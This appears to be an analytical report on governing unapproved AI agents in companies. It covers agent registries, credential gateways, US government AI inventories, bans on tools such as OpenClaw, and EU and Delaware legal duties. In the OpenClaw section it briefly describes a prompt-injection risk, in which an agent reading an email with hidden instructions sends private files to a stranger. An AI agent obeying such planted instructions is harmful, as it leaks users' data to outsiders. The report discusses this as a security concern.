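Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, tried to estimate how much such management helps. They simulated small, medium and large healthcare organisations over six months under four arrangements: no governance, a registry alone, a light version of a US risk framework, and their own five-layer system, which ties an agent's retirement to the cancellation of its credentials. Simulated organisations using the five-layer system had 56–63% fewer incidents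 than those with no governance. But the comparison mostly reflects the researchers' assumptions, because they assumed all the event probabilities and detection rates, and the registry-only model didn't explicitly include automatic retirement or policy enforcement. Still, it is a useful warning that about 80% of the benefit disappeared when adoption stalled partway.

### What commercial registries list

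Several companies sell registries. They tend to advertise a complete view, but explain in their documentation which agents are actually included. The table shows the position in 2026.

| Registry | Enters automatically | Doesn't enter by itself | Agents on rival platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AWS Agent Registry** | Agents and gateways on AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, once an administrator turns detection on | Agents that run anywhere else, including on ordinary AWS servers | Someone enters them or points the registry at a live address |
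| **Microsoft Agent 365** | Copilot Studio agents; Microsoft also promises shadow agents discovered in the company's Microsoft environment | Some agents for which a developer has already created a Microsoft identity template | Imported from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce and Databricks, after an administrator connects each one |
| **Google Cloud Agent Registry** | Google's built-in agents, and agents on its Agent Runtime service | Agents on two other Google services, unless the builder labels them | Someone enters them |
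| **Okta** | Nothing until an administrator connects a platform | Agents on platforms that Okta can't import from | Imported from at least seven platforms, including Microsoft's, Google's and Workday's |

AWS (2026) made its registry generally available on 31 August. Its launch post, *Manage agents, tools and skills at scale with AWS Agent Registry* (which survives in a copy from HKU SPACE), presents automatic detection as an answer to shadow AI. AWS's documentation limits that detection to two types of resource, both on AgentCore, and it works in only one geographical region at a time. It would miss the refund script whether it ran on the developer's laptop or on a rented AWS server.

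The automatic records also contain little information. AWS builds each name from an account number, a region and an identifier, rather than using the name the developer chose. The record lists no owner or purpose until somebody adds them. AWS records the version number when it first detects the agent and doesn't update it when the agent changes. If a developer adds a tool for editing customers' addresses and releases version 8, the approved record may still show version 7.

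Approval in this registry determines whether colleagues can find the agent in the catalogue. Caylent, an AWS partner, explains that the registry manages records while agents continue to run in their existing environments. Rejecting an agent hides it from searches, but an administrator who wants to stop it must do so in the environment where it runs.

Microsoft's registry may be incomplete, although Microsoft describes it as a complete inventory. Microsoft tells developers to register their identity templates and says some older ones may be missing. Copilot Studio agents are added as soon as someone creates them, according to Microsoft, so the registry covers a large group of low-code builders who are unlikely to register agents themselves. The registry can also list agents that have no identity of their own, so an entry doesn't show that anyone can control the agent's access.

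In mid-2026, Microsoft offered a preview of its feature for importing agents from rival platforms, with general release planned for July. An administrator connects each platform and presses a button to import its agents. Microsoft planned to add scheduled imports later. Connecting to Amazon Bedrock requires a key that can run and delete agents as well as list them, so the company also has to protect the registry's access. Okta says its registry is current each time a customer runs an import, so it too can be out of date between imports.

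Google Cloud's rules can put the burden on honest builders. Google Cloud says agents on its Kubernetes service enter the registry only if the builder adds a label. On its Cloud Run service, a builder who declares a program to be an agent must also give it an agent identity or the deployment fails, according to *Use automatic registration for agents*. A builder who doesn't declare it avoids that error. Google Cloud's *Register agents* says registration covers one project at a time, so agents elsewhere must be entered manually, but another version of the page describes a setting that gathers agents from several projects.

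### Agents that nobody declares

These rules only partly answer the main objection to registries. A registry that depends on declarations will list the agents of people who follow the rules, and the company probably has least to fear from them. Automatic entry records agents on supported platforms whether or not their builders declare them, but it misses home-made scripts and agents on a contractor's own computers.

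Oswal and Cadeddu made the strongest case against relying on builders to declare their agents in August 2026. They argue that companies set up employees' accounts and ordinary software services before they are used, but have to discover agents, because anyone who can call an API can create one. Some agents exist only for a single task. If a person has to register each one beforehand, builders will skip the step or, if it is slow, run their agents outside the system. Later controls don't help, because an access system can identify only the agents that sign in to it. A company that relies on declarations therefore controls only the agents whose builders comply, and Oswal and Cadeddu say these are not the agents of interest.

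The reply is that a company can make access depend on registration. An undeclared agent can then exist, but it can't do much. Most of the parts are in Oswal and Cadeddu's own design. At the retailer, it could work like this:

1. The retailer cancels every existing payments key and puts the only new one in a gateway, a program through which all refunds must pass.
2. The developer's script stops working. To get it going again, she registers the agent, and the head of support agrees to own it.
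3. When the agent starts, the system checks where it is running and under which account, then issues a credential that lasts a few minutes.
4. For each refund, the gateway checks the agent's identity, the amount and the kill switch before it sends the payment.
5. An unregistered copy of the script gets no credential, so the gateway refuses its refunds.

The first step is essential because, in Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the agent asks for permission and, if the answer is yes, carries out the action itself. A script with its own payments key could act without asking. The gate also protects only the systems behind it, so the same script could still read the support mailbox through an old OAuth grant. A company would do well to start with payments and customer records, where an undeclared agent could do the most damage, and accept that it will miss some agents that only summarise documents.

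Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge several drawbacks. Every action has to wait for a check, and if the checking system goes down, every agent stops. Each agent also needs a helper program running beside it to obtain credentials, which they call the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. The first agent takes several times as much code as an unmanaged one, though the tenth takes far less extra work. They sell such a system and have run it only in a few private pilots, without measured results. They also say that simpler checks inside the program are enough if an agent has a small, fixed set of actions, operates in one organisation and will never need its conduct verified by an outsider. The refund agent comes close to that description, and the payments provider's own limits might give the retailer most of the benefit.

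Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), a notice from 1 May, warned that agents would stop working unless administrators registered them again through a new interface by 15 June. Making operation depend on registration gets attention, but it can also switch off a useful agent because somebody missed a notice.

### Compulsory lists in the US government

US federal agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI since an executive order of December 2020, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. Because auditors have checked these inventories, they are the best available evidence of how complete a mandatory list becomes. They list "use cases", meaning applications of AI to a particular need, and many of these use techniques older than agents.

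The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found widespread faults in agencies' early AI inventories. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 20 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five gave comprehensive information for every entry. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided weren't AI. At 11 agencies, the number of reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

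The most detailed audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examined the inventory of the tax agency, the IRS, which grew from 10 entries in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. The audit found at least one fault in 62 of the 126 entries, or 49%. More than a quarter of the entries didn't state the expected benefit, and nearly a tenth omitted the project's status or stage of development.

The IRS also added entries late. It had started 43 of the projects before it first published a list in August 2022, but didn't add them to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. It began work on a tool for spotting insider threats in November 2022 and didn't list it until June 2025. Part of the delay came from changing rules about what counted as AI. Companies with no agreed definition of an agent are likely to have a similar problem.

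Some systems supplied by contractors were missing from the list altogether. The IRS used a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials told GAO they hadn't known ID.me was using AI. The criminal investigation unit had left out AI tools that help build cases, and planned to add seven entries. Those seven alone would mean the list had missed at least 5% of the total (7/133). The true share could be much higher, because the IRS hadn't searched thousands of contract documents for AI. Even a search might miss some systems, since contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology.

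The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations and issued a clearer policy in February 2026. In September, however, a Treasury inspector general found that the agency tracked data-quality checks for its high-impact models inconsistently, according to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). MeriTalk reported that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, although the law required one, and that its first, in March 2026, had seven entries. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general has since asked for an AI governance board.

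The Department of Homeland Security is a more encouraging case. GAO still found gaps in its 2023 inventory, but its January 2026 inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Repeated audits may have helped. The records still give little detail about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform, and complete entries don't prove that every system is listed.

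Companies could keep better records than the IRS, because software can fill in some entries that IRS officials had to submit by hand. But their records could also be worse, because a federal AI project normally needs a manager to approve resources, while someone may be able to build an agent over a weekend without approval. The IRS suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff, and its officials accepted partial entries because they preferred them to none. Accepting partial entries seems reasonable for agents too, as long as every entry must include, from the first day, the name of a person who has agreed to own the agent and the way to turn it off.

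## Does banning unapproved agents work?

Whether a ban on unapproved agents helps depends on why staff skipped approval and on whether the people who ignore the ban become harder to detect.

### Why staff go around approval

The most detailed account comes from the Australian interviews by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, the national science agency. The 32 interviewees held senior posts at the 27 infrastructure operators, of which ten were in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. They were mostly describing other people, so this is a manager's view of staff motives. They named seven drivers.

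| Driver | What interviewees described |
|---|---|
| **Pressure to save time** | AI sped up drafting and summaries, and helped staff meet deadlines |
| **Easy access** | Staff had public tools on their phones, often free |
| **Signals from the top** | Executives were keen on AI, and staff took this as permission to experiment |
| **Old systems** | Some databases dated from the 1980s, and approved tools couldn't always handle the data |
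| **Unclear limits on approved tools** | Vendors switched on AI features, and staff tried them before anyone had assessed them |
| **Little guidance** | Staff had to judge for themselves what was acceptable |
| **Slow budgets** | Operators planned four or five years ahead, and approved tools cost money |

A ban makes public tools harder to reach, but staff still have the same deadlines and access to the same databases. It may also fail to stop the people best able to build agents. Interviewees described administrators who could install anything and deployed tools without asking permission.

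Some people keep quiet about using AI even without a ban, and a ban gives them another reason to do so. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks.

### What the Australian operators did

Only a few operators blocked all unapproved AI tools. The only product every operator blocked was DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, following government advice. More relied on monitoring, including software that looks for confidential material leaving the company. At one operator, this software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

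Many operators also supplied an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, and some waited until staff had it before restricting public tools. Others displayed warnings, let managers formally accept the risk of an exception, or switched off a product's agent features but left the rest available. Nearly all relied on training, though it rarely covered shadow AI.

Interviewees doubted that blocking could end unapproved use, because staff can photograph a screen and continue on their own phones. One said that after a ban "we can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations".

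In Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' study, the only operator that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early. This is the study's best evidence for a ban, but it is one organisation's self-report, and its leaders couldn't easily have seen what staff did on their phones. An interviewee elsewhere said that anyone who denied having shadow AI was "probably dreaming". The researchers chose not to report how many operators used each control, so their results can't show which one worked best.

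### No shadow agents, or none that leaders could see?

None of the interviewees reported a shadow agent. One said staff use was "just chat" and that nobody was building agents in secret. But another said people were building their own document-retrieval systems, and that leaders didn't know about them until their builders wanted to share them.

These accounts are consistent, because a retrieval system that only answers questions isn't an agent. But the way the leaders found out about the retrieval system may not reveal agents. Its maker has a reason to mention it, since it becomes more useful when colleagues can search it too, whereas the online retailer's refund script works just as well if its developer never tells anyone.

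There may really have been no unapproved agents. One interviewee said that only a few well-trained people could reach the most sensitive systems. The interviews also began in December 2025, when personal agents such as OpenClaw had just appeared.

Alternatively, leaders may have been unable to see them. The monitoring that interviewees described mostly covered visits to public AI services and data leaving the company, so it might miss a script that changes records in internal systems.

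The interviews are good evidence against shadow agents that are both common and fairly easy to notice, but weak evidence against hidden ones. As a rough calculation, suppose 13 of the 27 operators had a shadow agent, and the leaders of each had a 10% chance of knowing about it. The chance that none of them would know is 0.9¹³, or about 25%, so hearing of no agents wouldn't be surprising. If the leaders had a 30% chance of knowing, that chance would be only about 1%. The story of the retrieval systems makes the 10% figure easier to believe.

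### Four policies compared

A ban can reduce the number of agents but leave a company knowing less about those that remain. Suppose the retailer has 100 unapproved agents and can see 60 of them in its logs. It then blocks the tools they use. Of the 60, 35 stop for good, 20 move to personal laptops and accounts, and 5 keep running and still appear in the logs.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
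|---|---|---|
| Visible in the logs | 60 | 5 |
| Hidden | 40 | 60 |
| **Total** | **100** | **65** |

In this invented example of a retailer's ban, the security team sees a 92% fall in the number of agents, but the total falls by 35% and the number of hidden agents rises by 50%. Nobody seems to have published real figures. *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* (Goyal, 2026) argues that bans increase security risks. That could be true of the retailer's ban, or the benefit of stopping 35 agents could outweigh the risk from the 20 that moved out of the team's sight.

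The table compares blocking with three alternatives.

| Policy | Likely effect on unapproved use | Likely effect on visibility | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocking** | Stops casual users; determined ones look for another route | Falls if agents move to personal devices | Managers' opinions, and one operator that blocked early |
| **Monitoring** | Little, unless somebody follows up | Rises for whatever the software can detect | Alerts about data, which don't count agents |
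| **Supplying approved tools** | Probably falls, but doesn't stop | Rises for work that moves to the approved tool | Surveys taken at one point in time |
| **Amnesty with registration** | Little at first, until the company retires or limits what it finds | Rises for agents whose makers come forward | Advice, without results |

The usual objection to blocking, that workers will switch to their own devices, comes from experience with chatbots and may be weaker for agents. A worker can copy a customer's complaint into a chatbot on her phone, but a script can't issue refunds from her phone without a payments key. If all refunds had to go through a gateway that accepted only registered agents, an unregistered script would fail wherever it ran. Workers could still use a home computer to run an agent that only summarises exported files. Companies may therefore do better to block an agent's access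 to important systems than to block the agent itself.

Monitoring lets a company see agents and contact the people who built them, for example through an on-screen notice. But the company may not act on what it finds. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn that repeated minor incidents can start to seem normal, and interviewees cited the lack of serious harm as a reason for leaving staff alone.

An amnesty lets staff declare what they have built without punishment. Built In's *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees* recommends a six-step programme that includes education, technical safeguards and turning the IT department from a gatekeeper into a partner. The security firm Kaspersky suggests blocking public AI tools for confidential data but letting staff use them for public data, such as advertising copy, if they declare the use through a company portal. Neither source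 gives results from a company that has tried its advice.

At the retailer, an amnesty might last six weeks. Each declared agent would get an owner and a review, and at the end the company would cancel all the old keys. If the retailer deleted the first ten agents that staff declared, other builders would probably stay silent. Many of the freelancers in Hwang and colleagues' study similarly saw little point in disclosing AI use under a ban. An amnesty also can't reach agents whose makers have left.

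### Do approved tools replace unapproved ones?

Advisers often recommend giving staff a good approved tool. Nick van der Meulen, a researcher quoted by MIT Sloan, says that banning AI tools won't work and that "not providing any tools also won't work". One of the Australian interviewees expected staff with a common tool to "use shadow AI less". But interviewees also said that staff kept using unapproved tools after the approved one arrived, partly from habit and partly because the approved tool did less.

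No figure for how much approved tools reduce unapproved use seems to be traceable to a measurement. The available surveys show only how common approved tools and unapproved use are. In TechTarget's *With shadow AI, sometimes the cure is worse than the disease*, an analyst reports that 79% of organisations officially supply AI services and that 53% of corporate knowledge workers admit using unapproved ones.

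If the 79% of organisations also employ about 79% of the workers, these two figures limit how much effect approved tools could have. The effect would be largest if every worker without an approved tool used unapproved AI. Those workers are 21% of the total, which leaves 32% of all workers who use unapproved AI despite having an approved tool, or about 40% of those who have one (32/79). So approved tools might cut unapproved use from 100% to 40%. They might also have no effect, in which case the rate would be 53% in both groups. The survey fits either result, but it does show that approved tools don't eliminate unapproved use.

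Some people may simply prefer what they already know. In a survey sponsored by IBM, 35% of American office workers aged 18 to 24 said they were likely to use only personal AI applications rather than approved ones, compared with 14% of other workers, according to IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?*

A large company could test for itself whether offering an approved agent-building tool reduces the number of unapproved agents. It could give the tool to a random half of its departments and to the rest three months later. Just before the second group gets the tool, the company would search both groups for unapproved agents in the same way. The difference between the groups would be a better guide than any of these surveys, though the search would miss agents that had moved to personal devices.

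### What the "bring your own AI" model assumes

Bello and Hastings report that prohibition leaves risk close to its baseline level. Their result comes from a model whose parameters they chose, partly from published research and partly by assumption, and they didn't measure risk in any company. Canale and Soulis cite the result to support their view that prohibition alone isn't enough.

The model has five levels of governance, starting with prohibition. At each level, the company has switched on some of seven families of security controls, such as software that stops confidential data leaving or gateways that block AI websites. The model also needs a starting gap, meaning the share of risk that existing governance frameworks don't cover in practice. Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of the frameworks' cover on paper can be enforced when staff use personal accounts, which gives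 a gap of about 0.77. Controls then reduce it:

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × share of the seven families in use)

Bello and Hastings report the first and last results in this table, and the others follow from their formula.

| Level | Control families in use | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
| Awareness | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| Guardrails | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
| Integrated | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
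| Optimised | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

Prohibition does badly because Bello and Hastings define it as a written ban with no technical controls and use it as the baseline, so the result was certain before they ran the model. The gateways a company would need to enforce a ban count towards the higher levels instead. A company that banned all personal AI and ran all seven families of controls would get the same 0.08 as one that allowed it under the same controls. The model compares a written ban with security software, so it can't be used to judge whether forbidding AI works better than permitting it.

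Bello and Hastings acknowledge most of this. They call the model directional rather than empirical, and they note that changing its main assumptions can't reverse the trend because the equations guarantee it. They modelled people using personal AI accounts, not agents acting on company systems.

Their real cases are more informative. In 2023 three Samsung engineers put confidential material, including source code, into ChatGPT within about 20 days of the company allowing it, and Samsung responded with a ban. Bello and Hastings consider this a weak response because the engineers still had the same work to do, but have no data on what Samsung's staff did afterwards. In 2026 an employee of a US community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and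 tightened access to data. Tightening access was probably more useful than blocking sites, because the employee had used a personal device.

### The OpenClaw bans

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, appeared in November 2025 and spread quickly. It can read files on a computer, control the mouse and keyboard, and take instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Ben Seri of the security firm Zafran told Fortune (2026), "The only rule is that it has no rules." Security researchers worried because the agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. If it reads an email with hidden instructions, for example, it might send private files to a stranger.

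In early February 2026, three South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, told staff not to use OpenClaw at work. Kakao said it wanted to protect its information assets, and its restriction covered the internal network and work devices, according to Financial News (2026).

In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw. The account comes from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, carried in The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some notices barred staff from installing OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. Others only required approval first. Several organisations had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal, which resembles registration more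 than a ban. Reuters could not immediately verify the account (Parashuraman, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026). Meanwhile, several Chinese local governments were offering subsidies to companies that built on OpenClaw.

None of these companies or agencies seems to have published a count of installations before and after its ban. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports that use continued to grow despite the warnings, but gives no figure. Use could also have grown among the general public without growing on Kakao's computers. In China, people began selling removal services on resale sites, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). Some customers may have been obeying a ban, and others just nervous.

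Naver also shows why the effect of a ban would be hard to isolate. Anthropic says Naver has deployed Claude Code across its entire engineering organisation, but it isn't clear whether this happened before or after the OpenClaw ban. If Naver's engineers did give up OpenClaw, they may have done so because of the ban, because they had an approved agent, or because they lost interest.

Companies could now measure the effect of a ban more easily. With Microsoft's controls, a company could count the managed Windows devices running OpenClaw for a month before blocking it and a month afterwards, although the count would miss agents on personal computers.

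### What can follow discovery

A company that finds an unapproved system doesn't have to delete it. In *Leaving the Shadow*, Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020) studied 27 shadow IT systems through 35 interviews. At one IT services firm, for example, an employee in a business unit maintained a customer database for the sales team on a local server. The researchers found four outcomes after discovery, shown here with what each could mean for the refund script.

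| Outcome | What it could mean for the refund script |
|---|---|
| **Removal** | The retailer disables the script, and support staff issue refunds by hand |
| **Replacement** | The retailer buys a payments system that handles refunds |
| **Continued use, managed by IT** | The IT department takes over the code, the account and the on-call duty |
| **Continued use, managed by the business unit** | The head of support owns the script, within limits agreed with IT |

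Companies tended to remove or replace systems with serious technical weaknesses, such as outdated software, or social ones, such as dependence on one employee who might leave. Four factors helped explain who managed the systems that survived: the importance of the task, the number of users, the strictness of company policy, and the trust between staff and the IT department.

The refund script has a social weakness because it depends on one developer, but the retailer could fix that by training a second person. The study predates today's agents. It also can't show how often each outcome occurs, because the researchers chose cases to explain the differences between them and could include only systems that had been discovered.

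Under a total ban, a company that finds an unapproved agent can only remove or replace it. This could make companies less likely to discover agents. The makers of the Australian retrieval systems came forward because they wanted colleagues to use what they had built, and they would have had less reason to come forward if they had expected to lose it.

### Where a strict ban makes sense

The case for a ban is much stronger when one mistake could injure people or cut off an essential service. Suppose an engineer at a water company connects an agent to the system that controls chlorine doses. If the agent misreads a sensor and raises the dose, the overchlorinated water may reach thousands of homes before anyone notices. The company can't sensibly wait for an accident like this before it decides on a policy, the way an office could learn from a few wrong refunds and recover the money. A failure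 at one infrastructure operator can also spread to others that depend on it.

A ban that drives some agents out of sight still reduces exposure if it cuts the number of agents by a larger factor than it lengthens the time they stay hidden. Suppose ten unapproved agents can reach the water company's controls, and each runs for 30 days before somebody finds it. That makes 300 agent-days of exposure. If a ban leaves only two agents, but they are better hidden and run for 90 days each, exposure falls to 180 agent-days. If those two ran for 180 days each, exposure would rise to 360 agent-days.

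Water companies can make a ban more likely to work by restricting access to the control system. If only a few trained people can sign in, and every program needs its own approved account, an agent on someone's laptop can't change the chlorine dose unless it uses an authorised engineer's login. To prevent that, the company would also need to keep unapproved software off those engineers' computers.

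SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that some government agencies and companies in regulated industries still prohibited ChatGPT altogether. A total ban is simpler to explain to staff, but it also forbids harmless uses, such as drafting a training guide, and gives people a reason to hide them. A water company could instead ban agents from its control systems and supply an approved tool for office work. It would still need a way to test and approve agents for the control systems, because an agent might eventually make the water safer by spotting a dangerous dose sooner than a person could.

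## What does the law expect leaders to know?

Suppose a mid-sized bank in the EU gets 12,000 job applications a year. Its head of recruitment hires a small software firm to build an agent that scores each application and emails a rejection to anyone who scores below 50. Recruiters choose whom to interview from the rest. The firm charges €40,000 to build the agent, too little to involve the purchasing department. It then runs the agent for a monthly fee, using its own account with a model provider. The agent goes live in October 2026 and will reject about 7,000 people a year. The board and the heads of IT and compliance have never heard of it.

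EU law gives the bank duties that someone can carry out only if they know the agent exists, and the bank owes those duties whether or not anyone knows. The law doesn't require directors to know every agent by name.

### The bank's duties as a user

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, calls an organisation that uses an AI system "under its authority" a deployer. The definition doesn't mention whether the organisation knows about the system. The head of recruitment commissioned the agent for the bank's own hiring, so the bank could hardly deny being its deployer. It would have a better argument if a recruiter had broken company rules by running a private script.

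The Act classes filtering job applications as a high-risk use (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). This may hold even when a human makes the final choice, because under the draft guidelines a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision (Angene, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, 2026). The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people, and scoring applicants almost certainly counts as profiling. A provider that claims the exemption must still document its reasons and register the system.

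The European Commission's online copy of *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The bank must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight of the agent to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must suspend the agent if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If its own staff apply for jobs through the agent, the bank must inform them and their representatives beforehand.

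Of these duties, the board is probably most likely to hear about the duty to send these notices, because a staff representative who receives one will ask questions. But a head of recruitment who doesn't know about Article 26 won't send any.

Two of the duties are weaker than they look. Deployers must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. The software firm holds some of this agent's records, so the bank has less to keep than if it ran everything itself. Banks can also meet the duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in financial-services law, so an inspector would use those rules to judge whether anyone was watching the agent.

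### Which dates and wording apply

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, and guides from earlier that year, including Kurtz and Krawiecka's paper, still give that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

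The high-risk rules may not apply to the bank's agent even after December 2027. They cover systems already in service only if the design changes significantly from that date, although public authorities must make their older systems comply by August 2030 regardless. The Act's original preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Rewording one line of the prompt probably wouldn't count, but letting the agent make job offers probably would.

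This creates an odd incentive to launch agents before the deadline, but the bank could lose the benefit if its records are poor. Without the agent's old prompts and model versions, it will struggle to show in 2029 that it is still running the system it launched in 2026. The new preamble also describes the exemption as covering systems "lawfully" in service, though the article itself doesn't contain that word. A regulator might use the preamble to argue that an agent launched in breach of data-protection law never qualified.

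The AI literacy duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this a binding obligation of means and says that the Council, which represents national governments, had wanted a voluntary rule.

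Article 4 covers staff and others who operate or use AI on the company's behalf, so it would include the software firm's employees. It doesn't mention directors. The bank could train every recruiter well without anyone telling the board about the agent, although a trainer who asked the recruiters what they use might well find out about it.

### When the bank becomes the provider

A provider has much heavier duties than a deployer, and an organisation can be a provider without writing the software itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the definition includes an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. "Putting into service" includes the organisation's own use.

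The bank commissioned the agent for its own use. If the agent's rejection emails come from "the bank's application assistant", the bank is probably the provider as well as the deployer. If the software firm sells the same screening product to 20 employers under its own brand, the firm is the provider. An internal tool with no name is harder to classify.

A deployer can also become a provider later under Article 25, for example by giving a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on deployers*). If a recruiter at a bank uses a low-code platform to build an agent that ranks applicants, even in an afternoon, the bank could become a provider without anyone signing a contract.

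Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider has to put the system through a conformity assessment, draw up an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the system, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. For recruitment systems, the provider does the assessment itself. The registration goes into an EU database, where competitors could in principle learn about the agent before the bank's directors know of it.

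Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must give a new provider technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Vendors of general-purpose tools have an obvious reason to specify this, and if they did, the bank would have a provider's duties without a right to the vendor's documents. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must also have a written agreement on the information and technical access the provider needs. This would oblige the bank to include some of the terms that lawyers already recommend for integrator contracts.

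The Act is less clear about chains of agents. Otsuka and colleagues object that it classifies risk but doesn't assign responsibility when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. Suppose the screening agent asks another company's agent to confirm an applicant's degree, and that agent also searches her social media. The bank still has its duties as a deployer, but it and the other company could plausibly blame each other for the search.

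### Lists the bank must already keep

The bank already has legal duties that bear on the agent, in addition to those that start in 2027. They come from the GDPR and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has governed how EU financial firms manage technology risk since January 2025. Both laws require written records.

| Record | What the bank must write down | What it would probably show of the agent |
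|---|---|---|
| **GDPR record of processing** | Purposes, kinds of people and data, kinds of recipient | "Recruitment", an entry that may be years old |
| **GDPR impact assessment** | The processing, why it is necessary, the risks to people and the safeguards | The agent, if somebody starts the assessment |
| **DORA register of technology suppliers** | Every contract for technology services, with the supplier and type of service | The software firm, but not necessarily the agent |
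| **DORA asset inventory** | Business functions that rely on technology, and the software and hardware behind them | The agent, if somebody enters it |

The processing record is the least useful for finding agents, because it is organised by purpose. The bank was sorting applications before it had the agent, so its entry in the record could remain accurate after the agent took over. An impact assessment would reveal far more. The GDPR requires one when a company systematically evaluates people by automated means and uses the results to make decisions that significantly affect them. The bank would also have to seek advice from its data-protection officer. But the head of recruitment would first have to realise that the agent needs an assessment.

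DORA's supplier register covers services provided on an ongoing basis. The software firm charges a monthly fee, so its contract belongs in the register. If the firm had handed over the code and left, there might have been no contract to list. The model provider may also be missing, since the register lists subcontractors mainly for services that support critical or important functions, and recruitment is unlikely to be one. The bank could compare the register with its payments ledger to find software firms it pays every month but hasn't listed. That would take somebody a day or two and would probably find this firm.

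The asset inventory comes closest to an agent inventory. It covers the software that supports the bank's functions, whoever built it, so it should include the screening agent. But like the registries that agent vendors sell, it depends on people declaring what they use.

A rejected applicant might expose the agent more effectively than any of these records. Under the GDPR, people can ask whether a company has made a solely automated decision with significant effects on them, and request meaningful information about the logic involved. The bank normally has a month to answer. Compliance staff would have to ask the recruitment team how it reached the decision, and would then learn that an agent had made it.

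DORA also has the most detailed rules for directors. It gives the bank's management body ultimate responsibility for managing technology risk and requires members of that body to keep their knowledge up to date through regular training. National authorities can penalise individual members for breaches, subject to national law. The board can delegate finding agents but remains responsible for whether the bank has a working method for doing so.

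### Directors' duties in Delaware

EU rules mostly apply to the company, whereas shareholders in a US company can sue its directors personally on the company's behalf. Delaware law matters most here because about two-thirds of the largest US companies are incorporated there. Suppose one of these companies owns the bank.

The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 decision on Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after employees allegedly gave doctors illegal payments for referring patients. The Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith attempt to ensure that the company has a reasonable system for getting information to them. It also called a claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that directors can be liable if they utterly failed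 to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases, carelessness isn't enough, because the directors must have known that they weren't doing their job.

For years courts dismissed nearly all such claims. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the complaint alleged that the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. The court treated food safety as "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and it found that ordinary reports on operations weren't a substitute for a system that brought that risk to the board.

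The case settled before trial, so the court never decided whether the directors breached their duty. A claim that survives this early stage can still be costly. Boeing's directors settled one over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

In January 2023, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe the same duty of oversight as directors, normally limited to the part of the business they run. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, formerly McDonald's head of personnel, of ignoring warnings about sexual harassment. The court said officers must gather information about their own area and report serious warnings upwards. About five weeks later, it dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings they received.

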